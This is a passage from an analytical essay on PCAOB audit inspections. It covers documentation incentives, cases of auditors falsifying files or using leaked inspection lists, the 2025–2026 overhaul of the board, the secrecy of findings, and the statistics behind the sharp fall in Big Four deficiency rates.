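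None of this shows that inspection caused the outcome effect. Supervisors had budgets to protect long before the PCAOB existed, and inspectors, unlike the seniors in the experiment, are supposed to judge whether the work met the standards rather than whether it found an error. An inspector who read about Sam's investigation should approve of it either way. But that approval never reaches Sam. If inspectors are satisfied, the published report doesn't mention the investigation, and the firm has still gone over budget. Inspection gives auditors a strong new reason to fill gaps in the file but little new reason to ask unusual questions, which the outcome effect already discourages.

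### Altered files

Once the firm knows that inspectors have chosen an audit, the chance of inspection rises from 9 per cent to 100 per cent. If an hour of writing for the file would still cut the chance of a finding by one percentage point, that hour is now worth $20,000 to the firm instead of $1,800. An hour spent on the distributor can no longer help anyone decide whether to sign, because the partner signed months ago. Some auditors have broken the rules on late additions to the file.

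In December 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, its largest fine until then, and sanctioned 12 of the firm's former partners and employees. The board found that the firm had knowingly issued a false audit report on the airline Gol's 2010 accounts. Before a PCAOB inspection in 2012, members of the firm altered working papers to hide problems with the audit, and some later gave false testimony to the board's investigators.

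The auditors in this case knew that the opinion was wrong and changed the records to conceal it. That makes the case a poor example of what critics mean by defensive auditing, in which auditors overlook a risk because they are too busy perfecting the file. More lenient inspections would have given these auditors less to fear, but would also have made the false opinion easier to hide.

A British case fits the critics' argument better. KPMG audited Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in January 2018. When the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, inspected KPMG's audit of Carillion's 2016 accounts, members of the audit team gave inspectors meeting minutes that looked as if they had been written during the audit. The team had actually written them after the inspection began. Staff also misled inspectors about KPMG's audit of another company, Regenersis.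 KPMG discovered the misconduct and reported it to the regulator.

In July 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million partly because the firm had reported itself and cooperated. It fined Peter Meehan, the partner in charge of the Carillion audit, £250,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. The case was about deceiving the inspectors and didn't depend on the quality of the audit. In October 2023 the regulator separately fined KPMG another £21 million over the Carillion audits themselves.

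Auditors have a reason to write minutes after the event only if they expect the inspector to judge the file rather than the discussion. If the meetings had taken place as described, honest auditors could have told the inspectors about them and admitted that nobody took notes, but under the American rules that explanation wouldn't have been enough on its own. A strict rule against undocumented work encourages auditors to keep good records during the audit, but it also gives those who didn't a reason to forge them.

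POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* recounts how KPMG's American firm got ahead of inspectors without forgery, by hiring a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection records with him. We can't tell from these cases how often auditors cheat, because only failed attempts become public.

### Whether writing improves the reasoning

Defenders of documentation argue that writing can help auditors think, and that critics are wrong to see the two as opposed. An auditor who has to explain a conclusion to a stranger may discover that the explanation doesn't work. The team auditing the retailer could agree in conversation that three years of return rates were enough. But if one of them had to write down why they hadn't looked at January's returns, and the only honest answer was a lack of time, the partner might find the extra hours to check them.

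Some evidence supports this view. Partners worked extra hours after a failed PCAOB inspection, which suggests they did more than fill in forms. In the study of internal inspections, preparation for an effective reviewer was associated with better reporting by the client, and much of that preparation presumably went into the audit file.

Written explanations may also help the person who reads them. Brazel and colleagues expected their budget note to work partly because earlier researchers had found, in a visual exercise, that recording how people reached their decisions made evaluators less prone to hindsight bias. Their note had a weaker effect. When Sam found nothing, seniors who read the note were somewhat more inclined to call the extra time a normal cost of the audit rather than lost time, although the difference was only borderline significant. They still gave Sam the same rating as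 seniors who hadn't read it.

That result is evidence against the idea that a better file alone will make reviewers fairer. The study didn't test whether writing the note would have improved Sam's own thinking, because the researchers wrote it. About a fifth of the seniors answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen an explanation, but excluding them didn't change the result.

Whether a memo can improve the audit or only defend it probably depends on when the auditor writes it. A memo written in January can still lead the team to recheck the returns records, but one written in March, after the partner has signed and while the team is assembling the final file, can only defend the opinion. Ernst & Young's consultation over Medicis shows that writing achieves little at that stage.

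An experiment could settle much of this by having some auditors write their reasons before reaching a conclusion and others afterwards, then counting the errors each group missed. None of the inspection studies described here made that comparison. They measured hours, ratings, opinions and clients' accounts, and their results are consistent with documentation improving judgment on some audits and only protecting the auditor on others. An inspector who sees only the finished memo may have trouble telling which happened, but the dates in the file can help.

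## The case that oversight is too secret and too easily weakened

While auditors who complain about defensive work mostly want inspectors to ask for less, investor advocates, some former PCAOB board members and some legal scholars think inspection puts too little pressure on audit firms. They believe inspection works through this pressure, and that the pressure is too weak because investors see so little of what inspectors find. They also worry that a new administration can soften the whole regime without changing the law.

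### What investors don't find out

Suppose inspectors conclude that the clothing retailer's auditor had too little evidence for the returns reserve. The published report identifies the retailer only as "Issuer C". The retailer's shareholders may vote a few months later on whether to keep the auditor, and they can't tell that the finding is about their company. The retailer's audit committee may not know either, because the PCAOB allows audit firms to share findings with audit committees but doesn't require it.

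In his July 2020 speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member, argued that much of this secrecy is the PCAOB's own choice. The speech separates what Congress required from what the first board decided in 2004. The table combines his account with the rules on disciplinary cases.

| What the public doesn't see | Who decided |
|---|---|
| The name of a company whose audit was deficient | The PCAOB |
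| Criticism of a firm's quality control system, if the firm fixes the fault within 12 months | Congress |
| Any other description of that system | The PCAOB |
| Disciplinary charges, until the case is over | Congress |

The first board disagreed about naming companies. One of its members, Kayla Gillan, later told POGO that she had favoured it but the SEC had opposed it, fearing for the companies' share prices. The board also worried that describing a firm's quality control without its faults would give a "distorted and misleading impression". That worry seems sound, because a report that described a firm's training programme but couldn't add that partners ignored it would mislead readers. Brown thought the board could overcome the problem but didn't explain how.

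Brown had a stronger case for naming companies. Audit committees could supervise their auditors better if they knew about deficiencies. An auditor who relies on a foreign affiliate for part of an audit would learn if the affiliate's work had fallen short. Researchers could also connect findings to particular accounts, which Aobdia could do only because he worked at the PCAOB. Brown expected little harm to the companies, since a finding doesn't mean their accounts are wrong. But investors may miss that distinction, and a company's share price could fall because its auditor wrote too little down, even if its accounts are correct.

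Brown also suggested a milder option: publishing a list of all the companies whose audits the PCAOB had inspected, perhaps every three years, without saying which audits had failed. This would avoid most of the stigma, but it might help firms predict future selections, a risk the PCAOB would have to weigh. The board can disclose more of its findings without action by Congress. In June 2020 it added Part I.B to its reports, and it had not previously made public most of the breaches listed there.

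Even some officials who want lighter inspections criticize the secrecy of disciplinary cases. In March 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that firms try to "slow roll" PCAOB cases so that disclosure comes years later, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). In the Medicis case, Ernst & Young settled 11 months after it was charged, and until then its other clients had no official way of knowing about the charges.

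### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

Inspectors need to keep some things secret, above all which audits they will inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG had that information in advance.

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found 23 of 50 KPMG audits deficient, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had helped inspect the firm. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that Sweet downloaded confidential material before he left and told his new supervisors which clients the PCAOB planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, gave him access to more of it until she joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, then leaked inspection plans to her.

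The material included the criteria for choosing audits and the focus areas of planned inspections, as the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2019) explains. KPMG could therefore learn which files inspectors would read and which parts of those files. Sweet, Holder and three senior partners allegedly reviewed the working papers for at least seven banks on the list. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes a programme to revise working papers after KPMG had issued its audit reports.

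KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, according to Mondaq's *Accounting firm settles SEC charges of using stolen data*. Investors who took the better results as a sign of better auditing had no way of knowing otherwise. A former KPMG partner also used confidential information about another audit firm's inspection to win business. That information was valuable largely because clients couldn't read it themselves, which supports the case for publishing more.

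In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million. The penalty also covered cheating on internal exams. Some staff had changed a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. Sweet settled separately and agreed to be barred from practising before the SEC.

Prosecutors charged all six in January 2018, and four pleaded guilty. The other two, Wada and David Middendorf, formerly KPMG's national managing partner for audit quality, went to trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud, a crime that requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

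The appeals depended on whether an inspection list is property. The trial judge had thought so, because the PCAOB had spent time and money compiling the lists. But in December 2022 the appeals court held in another case, about leaked Medicare plans, that a government agency's confidential information about its coming regulations was not property. Prosecutors gave up the convictions in July 2023. They conceded in a *Motion Information Statement*, filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power.

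The appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal that December, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). By March 2024 the courts had also vacated the convictions of the four who pleaded guilty. One of them, Holder, had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). None of the six now has a conviction from the case. The SEC can still punish accountants who trade in inspection lists, but prosecutors would probably struggle to bring another wire fraud case.

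### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the clause. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, recounts this in the CLS Blue Sky Blog and describes the SEC as a second threat to the board. The SEC could weaken the PCAOB without a new law because it already controlled the board's membership and budget.

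The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. On 30 January 2026 the SEC (2026) named four new members to the five-seat board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young. Only George Botic, who once ran the inspection programme, kept his seat. The law firm Parker Poe points out in *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* that new administrations have reshuffled the board before, but it told clients to expect "less harsh inspection results and fewer enforcement actions".

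The PCAOB's 2026 budget shows how the SEC influences the board. In October 2025 the old board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). By 19 December, after pressure from the SEC, it had voted unanimously to cut that pay by roughly half, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports. In January the SEC (2026) approved the budget, which cut total spending by 9.4 per cent, or $37.6 million. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent, but these five salaries account for only a small part of the saving. The PCAOB also expected to shrink from 864 positions to 817 by the end of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

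On 19 November 2026 the PCAOB's new board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12 per cent below the 2025 budget before adjusting for inflation. The SEC must still approve it. The board adopted a five-year plan the same day, and Umesh reports that it directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Under that plan, an auditor who signed without enough evidence, but whose client's accounts happened to be correct, might be less likely to be punished. In August the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

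A 12 per cent budget cut leaves most of the PCAOB intact, and Kramer acknowledges that other agencies have lost more. The critics are more concerned about how easily the cut happened. In December 2024, SEC commissioner Lizárraga praised the PCAOB's larger 2025 budget in *Integrity And Transparency In Financial Reporting* as a credible way to protect investors. Thirteen months later the SEC was cutting its budget, although the PCAOB's duties under the Act were the same. In 2002 the Public Oversight Board had proposed a more insulated regulator, which would have been much harder to remake.

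### Challenges that leave little trace

In July 2026 King & Spalding told audit firms there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully. The law firm expected the new board, and if necessary the SEC, to be more receptive to complaints, although the legal test hadn't changed and the inspection staff were largely the same.

The law firm King & Spalding drew its evidence from the passages the PCAOB blacks out while the SEC considers a challenge. The PCAOB blacked out part of a December 2025 report on the audit firm Mancera, then reissued the report with a new label on the passage. The new label cited the SEC's review rule as the basis for the redaction but no longer mentioned a pending decision, which suggests that Mancera won. A September 2025 report on another audit firm, GreerWalker, still had its original redactions when King & Spalding wrote. The SEC's normal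 deadlines would have run out in about January, or in March if the autumn's government shutdown paused them. King & Spalding inferred that GreerWalker had probably won too, though the SEC can extend its deadlines.

In two other cases the PCAOB later published the hidden text. The SEC may have rejected the challenges, or it may have made the PCAOB revise the findings first.

This is weak evidence of a broader change. King & Spalding names four challenged reports, while the PCAOB publishes more than 150 a year, and it can't confirm how any of the challenges ended. The law firm also sells help with such challenges, and its alert ends by recommending its own lawyers. Audit firms may still act on the advice, because even a failed challenge delays publication of the finding and costs them little more than legal fees.

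King & Spalding also advised firms to ask the SEC to have every sign of a redaction removed. Readers would then never learn that a finding had existed, and clients would be less likely to ask about it. Investors can now at least see from a black bar that there was a dispute.

Firms can also persuade the board to drop a finding at the draft stage, which leaves no public trace. Kramer admits he is speculating, but he suspects this may have happened in the 2025 inspections, when deficiency rates at the Big Four fell sharply. All four reports had carried the same date a year earlier. This time KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated 21 May 2026, PricewaterhouseCoopers' 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. Kramer thinks objections from PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young could explain their later dates. If the reports were changed, he thinks the board is more likely to have changed them than the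 SEC, because no redacted versions appeared.

Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant are both former Ernst & Young partners, and neither regulator has said whether the two stayed out of decisions about the firm. Even if those decisions were all proper, the confidentiality rules might prevent the regulators from proving it.

### Why confidentiality and political control have defenders

Confidentiality makes it easier for firms to be candid. In March 2002 Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of PricewaterhouseCoopers and of the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, asked the Senate to protect the new regulator's interviews, materials and findings by law. The history of peer review supports him, because fear of helping plaintiffs kept reviewers away from the Enron audits. PCAOB inspectors can examine audits that are being litigated because the Act keeps the inspectors' papers out of civil lawsuits.

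The 12-month rule gives firms another reason to cooperate, since a firm that expected a criticism to be published anyway would have less reason to fix the problem quickly. Closed hearings protect people the regulator has accused but not yet found at fault. Publicity at the start could have ended Mark Laccetti's career, even though he eventually won his appeal.

These are good reasons to protect working papers, interviews and unproven charges. They are weaker reasons to hide which companies' audits the PCAOB inspected once a report is final, and they hardly justify concealing that the SEC overturned a finding.

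Atkins defends the budget cut on democratic grounds. In the SEC's January announcement, he called the agency's supervision "a crucial check on the considerable authority" the PCAOB has over audit firms, and said the support fee "functions as a tax".

The PCAOB's levy fell by $68.9 million in 2026. Voters elect the president who appoints the SEC's commissioners, and an elected government may reasonably decide that a regulator has become too expensive or too intrusive. Researchers haven't established how much the PCAOB should spend, so nobody can show that its 2025 budget was the right one.

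That argument works better for budgets and appointments than for individual findings. The SEC announced the pay cuts and the new members, so anyone could object to them, but investors can't object to the removal of a finding they have never heard of.

The PCAOB's new board has promised to be clearer about what inspectors find. Board member Mark Calabria, an economist, said in July 2026 that a report that is "too delayed, too opaque or too difficult to compare across firms" loses much of its value, according to Accounting Today. The PCAOB could therefore become more open and less demanding at the same time.

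Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditor whether any finding in the PCAOB's draft inspection report was missing from the final one, and request the correspondence that explains why. The PCAOB has confirmed that firms may answer, and New York Stock Exchange rules may already require listed companies' audit committees to ask. Congress could ask the firms and the regulators the same questions under subpoena, although Kramer notes that no court has decided whether the confidentiality rules would prevent this.

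## What a deficiency finding measures

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. People who think the PCAOB has become too lenient and people who think it was always too harsh both rely on this rate, but they disagree about what a finding is. To the PCAOB, a finding means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Many auditors see it as one expert disagreeing with another about how much evidence was enough.

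A single audit can contain both kinds of problem. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors criticised how Deloitte had tested revenue at a consumer goods company. Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that certain business units used to record revenue, and some of its other tests used samples that were too small. Anyone who read the file could confirm that tests of the price controls were missing, though they might argue about whether Deloitte needed to do them. The right sample size is much more a matter of degree, and one experienced auditor could reasonably choose 40 items where another would choose 60.

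The latest reports on the Big Four cover 129 audits with Part I.A findings over three years. In 44 of them, about a third, inspectors found that the firm had not tested any control over a significant risk. Most of the other common findings are that the firm didn't do "sufficient" testing. It's hard to tell from that wording how debatable a finding is, because insufficient testing can mean a slightly small sample or almost no work.

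### Findings and other signs of a poor audit

If findings were mostly opinion, they should have little connection with other signs of poor auditing. Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* tests this by comparing fifteen measures that academics use to judge audits from the outside with confidential results from PCAOB inspections of individual audits and from audit firms' internal inspections.

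Three of the fifteen measures matched both sets of results:

- whether the company restated its accounts
- whether it reported a profit that just reached or passed zero, which can be a sign that management adjusted the figures to avoid showing a loss
- the size of the audit fee

Another seven academic measures matched only one set of results, and five matched neither. Aobdia concludes that academics and practitioners share common ground in identifying low-quality audits. That seems fair, but the overlap is limited. Most of the academic measures are indirect, so when one disagrees with an inspection, we can't tell which is wrong.

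Restatements are the most persuasive of the three because the company has admitted an error. But inspections sometimes cause restatements, so part of the connection between restatements and deficiency findings could be circular. This objection applies less to the audit fee because the client normally agrees to it long before anyone inspects the audit.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* examines whether PCAOB reports and the old peer reviews distinguished better audit firms from worse ones. The researchers judged audit quality by unusual accruals, restatements, profits that just met analysts' forecasts, and going-concern opinions. They found that PCAOB reports did distinguish better firms from worse ones, but found no evidence that peer review opinions did.

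This fits the complaint from 2000 that firms with weaker practices could still pass peer review, but it doesn't show that each PCAOB finding is right. Even if inspectors are wrong about one audit in five, the firm with the most findings will still usually be the weakest, as long as inspectors make mistakes equally often at every firm.

### How often a finding leads to a restatement

The profession's main evidence against deficiency findings is that restatements rarely follow them. Teitelbaum (2024), in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?*, gives a count by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's advocacy body, where she is a senior director. Between 2009 and 2022, the PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits by the American firms it visits every year and found 1,451 of them deficient, or 31 per cent. Only 37 inspections resulted in a "Big R" restatement, in which the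 company tells investors they can no longer rely on its earlier accounts.

Even if all 37 restatements came from deficient audits, only about 2.5 per cent of those audits would have led to a restatement. But inspectors usually can't tell whether the accounts are right, so an inspection that leads to no restatement doesn't confirm that they are. Teitelbaum therefore goes too far in concluding that inspections have confirmed these firms' opinions 99 per cent of the time.

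The count also leaves out changed opinions on internal control and most errors that companies correct. By the Center's figures, Big R restatements had fallen to 18 per cent of all restatements before the pandemic. The PCAOB's latest reports on KPMG, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers cover the 2023 and 2024 inspections, which found 88 deficient audits across the three firms. In eight cases, or 9 per cent, the company then restated its accounts, made a smaller correction or revised its report on internal control. That is more than three times the share in the Center's count.

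Most companies' accounts are right to begin with, so a low restatement rate doesn't show that the auditors did good work. Suppose 3 per cent of companies would publish materially wrong accounts if nobody audited them properly, and inspectors identify 100 audits in which the auditor did nothing except sign the opinion. About 97 of those companies would have nothing to restate. We might therefore see a restatement rate of 2.5 per cent whether every finding exposed a worthless audit or only a trivial fault in the paperwork.

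To tell these apart, we would need to know whether deficient audits are followed by more restatements than audits that passed. The Center's count can't show this, because it includes only restatements that resulted from an inspection. Aobdia made this comparison and found that findings and restatements are positively correlated.

Some errors also never come to light, and others do so without the inspectors' help. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. It may be the restatement that the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes as unrelated to the PCAOB's review. If so, inspectors reviewed parts of that company's audit, but something other than their review exposed the error in its accounts.

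Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, in *The State of Audit Quality*, make a more careful case that audits are better than inspection results suggest. They think we should judge audits mainly by whether the audited accounts are free of material misstatements. Auditors do well by that measure, since the rate of Big R restatements since 2007 has been low compared with the 5 per cent risk of a wrong opinion that auditors often accept as a rule of thumb. The researchers estimate that announcements of these restatements cost shareholders about $25 a year for every $100,000 of market value. They contrast this with the PCAOB chair's description of a 46 per cent deficiency rate as "unacceptably high". One of the researchers holds a professorship funded by Ernst & Young.

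They also cite 4,412 deficient audits and 233 restatements between 2004 and 2021, a rate of 5.3 per cent. This is about twice the Center's figure, probably in part because they don't count only Big R restatements. They call the number surprisingly low, given that inspectors mostly choose risky audits. SEC reviews seem to find errors at a similar rate. The researchers cite a study of 6,702 cases in which the SEC wrote to a company with questions about its filings. Only 211, about 3 per cent, appeared to lead to a restatement.

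How reassuring this is depends on how many misstatements go undetected, and estimates vary widely. Doxey and colleagues discuss a study that used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, after which new auditors examined its former clients. It suggested that 41 per cent of companies were materially misstating their accounts before Sarbanes-Oxley. In a recent survey, no executive admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. The survey also used a list experiment, in which executives report only how many statements on a list apply to them, without saying which ones. From those answers, an estimated 12.4 per cent of executives had companies that had committed such fraud in the past five years, with a margin of error from about 1 to 24 per cent.

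Doxey and colleagues doubt the high estimates because many people, from short sellers to new finance chiefs, have the chance to discover an error and often a reason to expose it. They are probably right that large misstatements are less common than an investor would fear from a 46 per cent deficiency rate. But investors can't tell from the restatement rate how much of the credit belongs to auditors and how much to companies that keep honest books.

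### Why the rate doesn't describe all audits

Even if every finding were correct, the deficiency rate would not measure the share of a firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors look for risky audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky and 800 are ordinary. If 25 per cent of the risky audits and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones are deficient, the firm has 90 deficient audits, or 9 per cent of the total. Inspectors who choose 48 risky audits and 16 ordinary ones should expect to find about 13 deficient audits out of 64. The published rate would be 20 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

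If the inspectors then chose 32 of each kind, the rate would fall to 15 per cent without any auditor doing anything differently.

The Big Four's figures for 2025 show the same pattern. Inspectors found 19 deficient audits among the 192 chosen for risk, or 10 per cent, and only one among the 64 chosen at random or through the target team. The random audits are better suited to estimating how the firms perform overall, but there are too few of them. Even if all 64 had been chosen at random, one deficient audit would be consistent with a true rate between almost zero and about 8 per cent.

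Inspectors also read only part of each file, which biases results in the other direction. An audit can pass because they didn't look at the area where the auditor did poor work. We don't know how much this offsets the effect of choosing risky audits. The PCAOB warns in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) that results aren't necessarily comparable between firms or from one year to the next.

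### The fall from 26 to 8 per cent

Most people nevertheless use the rate to compare one year with another. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Big Four's combined rate was 26 per cent in both the 2022 and 2023 inspections. It then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The table shows how many of the inspected audits were deficient. Its figures come from the PCAOB's reports, except Deloitte's 2024 result, which comes from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

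| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 |
| Ernst & Young | 22 of 59 | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| All four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| Chosen for risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| Chosen at random or by the target team | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

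If the true rate had been the same in 2024 and 2025, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 10,000, based on a standard test for comparing two proportions. Kramer, who used an AI model for the calculation and checked it himself, got 1 in 14,000. Both figures assume the audits are independent, which isn't quite right because a firm's teams share training and methods. The real probability is therefore higher, but chance is still a poor explanation.

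Ernst & Young accounts for 15 of the 30 fewer deficient audits. The rate at the other three firms still drops from 17 to 9 per cent, but chance would produce a gap that large about once in 50 times. None of the three improved enough on its own to rule out chance.

The earlier fall, from 26 to 20 per cent, is much weaker evidence of a real change, because chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in nine. The PCAOB nonetheless credited its own "focused efforts" to drive improvement when it announced the 2024 results.

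**Changed selection.** The mix of audits barely changed between 2024 and 2025. In both years, inspectors chose 48 audits at each firm based on risk and 12 at random. They also kept reviewing the same kinds of work. They found problems in 20 of the 179 Big Four audits where they reviewed revenue in 2024, and in eight of 185 in 2025.

Selection looks like the least likely explanation for the fall in the deficiency rate. If inspectors had chosen less difficult audits and called them risky, that would have lowered the rate only among audits chosen for risk. The rate among the others also fell, from 20 per cent in 2023 to 2 per cent in 2025, though the numbers are small and the target team studies different topics each year.

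**Better audits.** Ernst & Young calls its result the best it has ever had and attributes it to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) describes more use of AI and data analysis, more training, and a redesign of work so that teams can concentrate on difficult judgments. These changes could well help, but the firm offers no evidence that separates their effect from the effects of anything else that happened that year.

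The timing is consistent with real improvement. Most of the audits inspected in 2025 covered financial years ending in 2024, so auditors would have finished many of them under the old PCAOB board, before its chair left in July 2025. Low rates are also not new. Ho and Flook note that inspectors found deficiencies in only two of 53 Deloitte audits in 2020.

Other American firms also improved. BDO's rate fell from 60 to 34 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and Grant Thornton's from 48 to 33 per cent. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the rates for firms outside the big international networks. The rate fell from 52 to 18 per cent among American firms of this kind that the PCAOB inspects every year, and from 53 to 32 per cent among the smaller ones, although the PCAOB doesn't inspect the same small firms each year.

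Kramer suspects that the board softened its review by dropping findings at the draft stage. He calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a 2025 rate of 14 to 17 per cent. That would mean 36 to 44 deficient audits instead of 20, so the board would have had to drop about 16 to 24 findings to account for the difference. But the trend he extends rests largely on the 2024 fall, which may have been luck.

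The new board can't be the whole explanation, because the drop began to show before its new members arrived. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that George Botic, then acting chair, announced lower preliminary rates in September 2025 and credited the firms. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that he was certain rates would drop again but said it was too early to know by how much. A modest drop in the autumn could therefore have become a large one by the time the board approved the reports. The inspectors may also have become more lenient by September, after the change of chair.

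Small American firms improved a lot, which would be odd if the PCAOB had protected only the firms with the most political influence. The deficiency rate of foreign firms in the big networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent, when it should have fallen if inspectors had lowered their standards everywhere.

Regulators elsewhere saw no comparable improvement in 2025. CPAB (2026), Canada's audit regulator, reported significant findings in 34 per cent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that inspection findings rose slightly worldwide in the 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators. That rise is hard to reconcile with the firms' explanation, because their networks presumably share some of the new technology. The fall in findings in 2025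 seems to have been mostly American, which could mean that American firms improved or that their regulator changed.

The PCAOB's staff published an update on the 2025 inspections on 22 October 2026. Jha quotes Logothetis as saying that the PCAOB was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results". Audits probably did improve somewhat, given how many kinds of American firm the fall reached and when the auditors did the work. But the public evidence doesn't show how much of the fall this improvement explains, and the figures don't prove that the Big Four did 60 per cent fewer bad audits in a single year.

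### Giving two inspectors the same file

The most direct way to test whether a finding is more than a single expert's opinion would be to have two independent inspection teams review the same audit file. Aobdia instead compares inspection results with outside measures.

The result would need careful interpretation, because two teams will often agree by chance. Suppose each team fails 20 of the same 100 audits. If they chose at random, they would both fail about four and both pass about 64, so they would agree on about 68. If they instead both failed 15 and both passed 75, they would agree on 90, which is 22 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 32. That is reasonably good agreement, but each team would still have passed five of the 20 audits that the other failed.

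The test could also show why inspectors disagree. They might read different parts of the file, notice different gaps, or notice the same gap and disagree about whether it belongs in Part I.A. The PCAOB could reduce the first kind of disagreement by telling both teams which areas to read. If inspectors mostly noticed the same gaps but disagreed about which belong in Part I.A, auditors would have a good case that findings about "sufficient" evidence depend heavily on who the inspector is.

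Strong agreement between two inspection teams wouldn't prove that they are right, because people with the same training can both insist on a memo that does nothing for investors. To test whether they are right, researchers would still have to check whether the audits that both teams failed were more likely to contain errors.

A version of the same test could help explain the fall in 2025. The PCAOB could give current inspectors a mix of audit files from the 2023 and 2025 inspections, which firms still have to keep, without telling them the earlier results. If the current inspectors failed the 2023 audits about as often as the original inspectors did, and the 2025 audits much less often, the audits probably improved. If they passed many of the audits that failed in 2023, inspectors have probably become more lenient.

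## What to judge: the file, the outcome or the firm's system

Having two teams read the same file would show how consistently inspectors judge files, but not whether the file is the best thing to judge. A regulator could instead look at whether the accounts later proved wrong, or at how the firm trains, supervises and checks its auditors. The PCAOB has always done some of each. In 2026 its new board began to shift its emphasis from individual audits to firms' quality control systems.

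### What each choice rewards

| What the reviewer judges | What this rewards | How auditors can game it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning in the file | Gathering evidence and explaining a conclusion before signing | Writing for the reviewer, or supplying the reasons afterwards |
| How the accounts turned out | Catching errors by any method | Dropping risky clients, or resisting a correction that would expose an earlier mistake |
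| The firm's quality control system | Training, supervision and checks that reach every audit | Adopting policies that partners ignore, or testing them gently |

The outcome is a poor guide to one person's work, although it is what investors care about most. Suppose a careful partner's clients restate 1 per cent of their annual accounts and a careless partner's clients restate 3 per cent. Each partner signs five audits a year for ten years. The careless partner has a 22 per cent chance of finishing without a restatement, and the careful one has a 40 per cent chance of at least one. A regulator that punished partners for restatements would let off many careless partners and punish many careful ones.

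At a firm with 1,000 audits a year, the same rates would produce about 10 or about 30 restatements, a gap too large to be likely from luck alone. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about firms than about individuals, provided that the firms have similar clients and somebody finds the errors.

Judging the file makes the verdict depend much less on luck. If the clothing retailer's auditors check January's returns, they deserve the same credit whether the rate turns out to be 5 per cent or 6. But the reviewer sees only what the auditors wrote down. Judging the firm's system can improve audits that no inspector will review, although the reviewer then sees the audit work less directly.

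### Rewards as well as penalties

A regulator can hold auditors to account for how they reached a judgment or for how it turned out, and can use rewards or penalties in either case. The accounting researchers Peecher, Solomon and Trotman (2013) thought auditors faced too many penalties tied to bad outcomes. In *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors and related research questions*, they proposed judging auditors more on process and adding rewards for good judgment.

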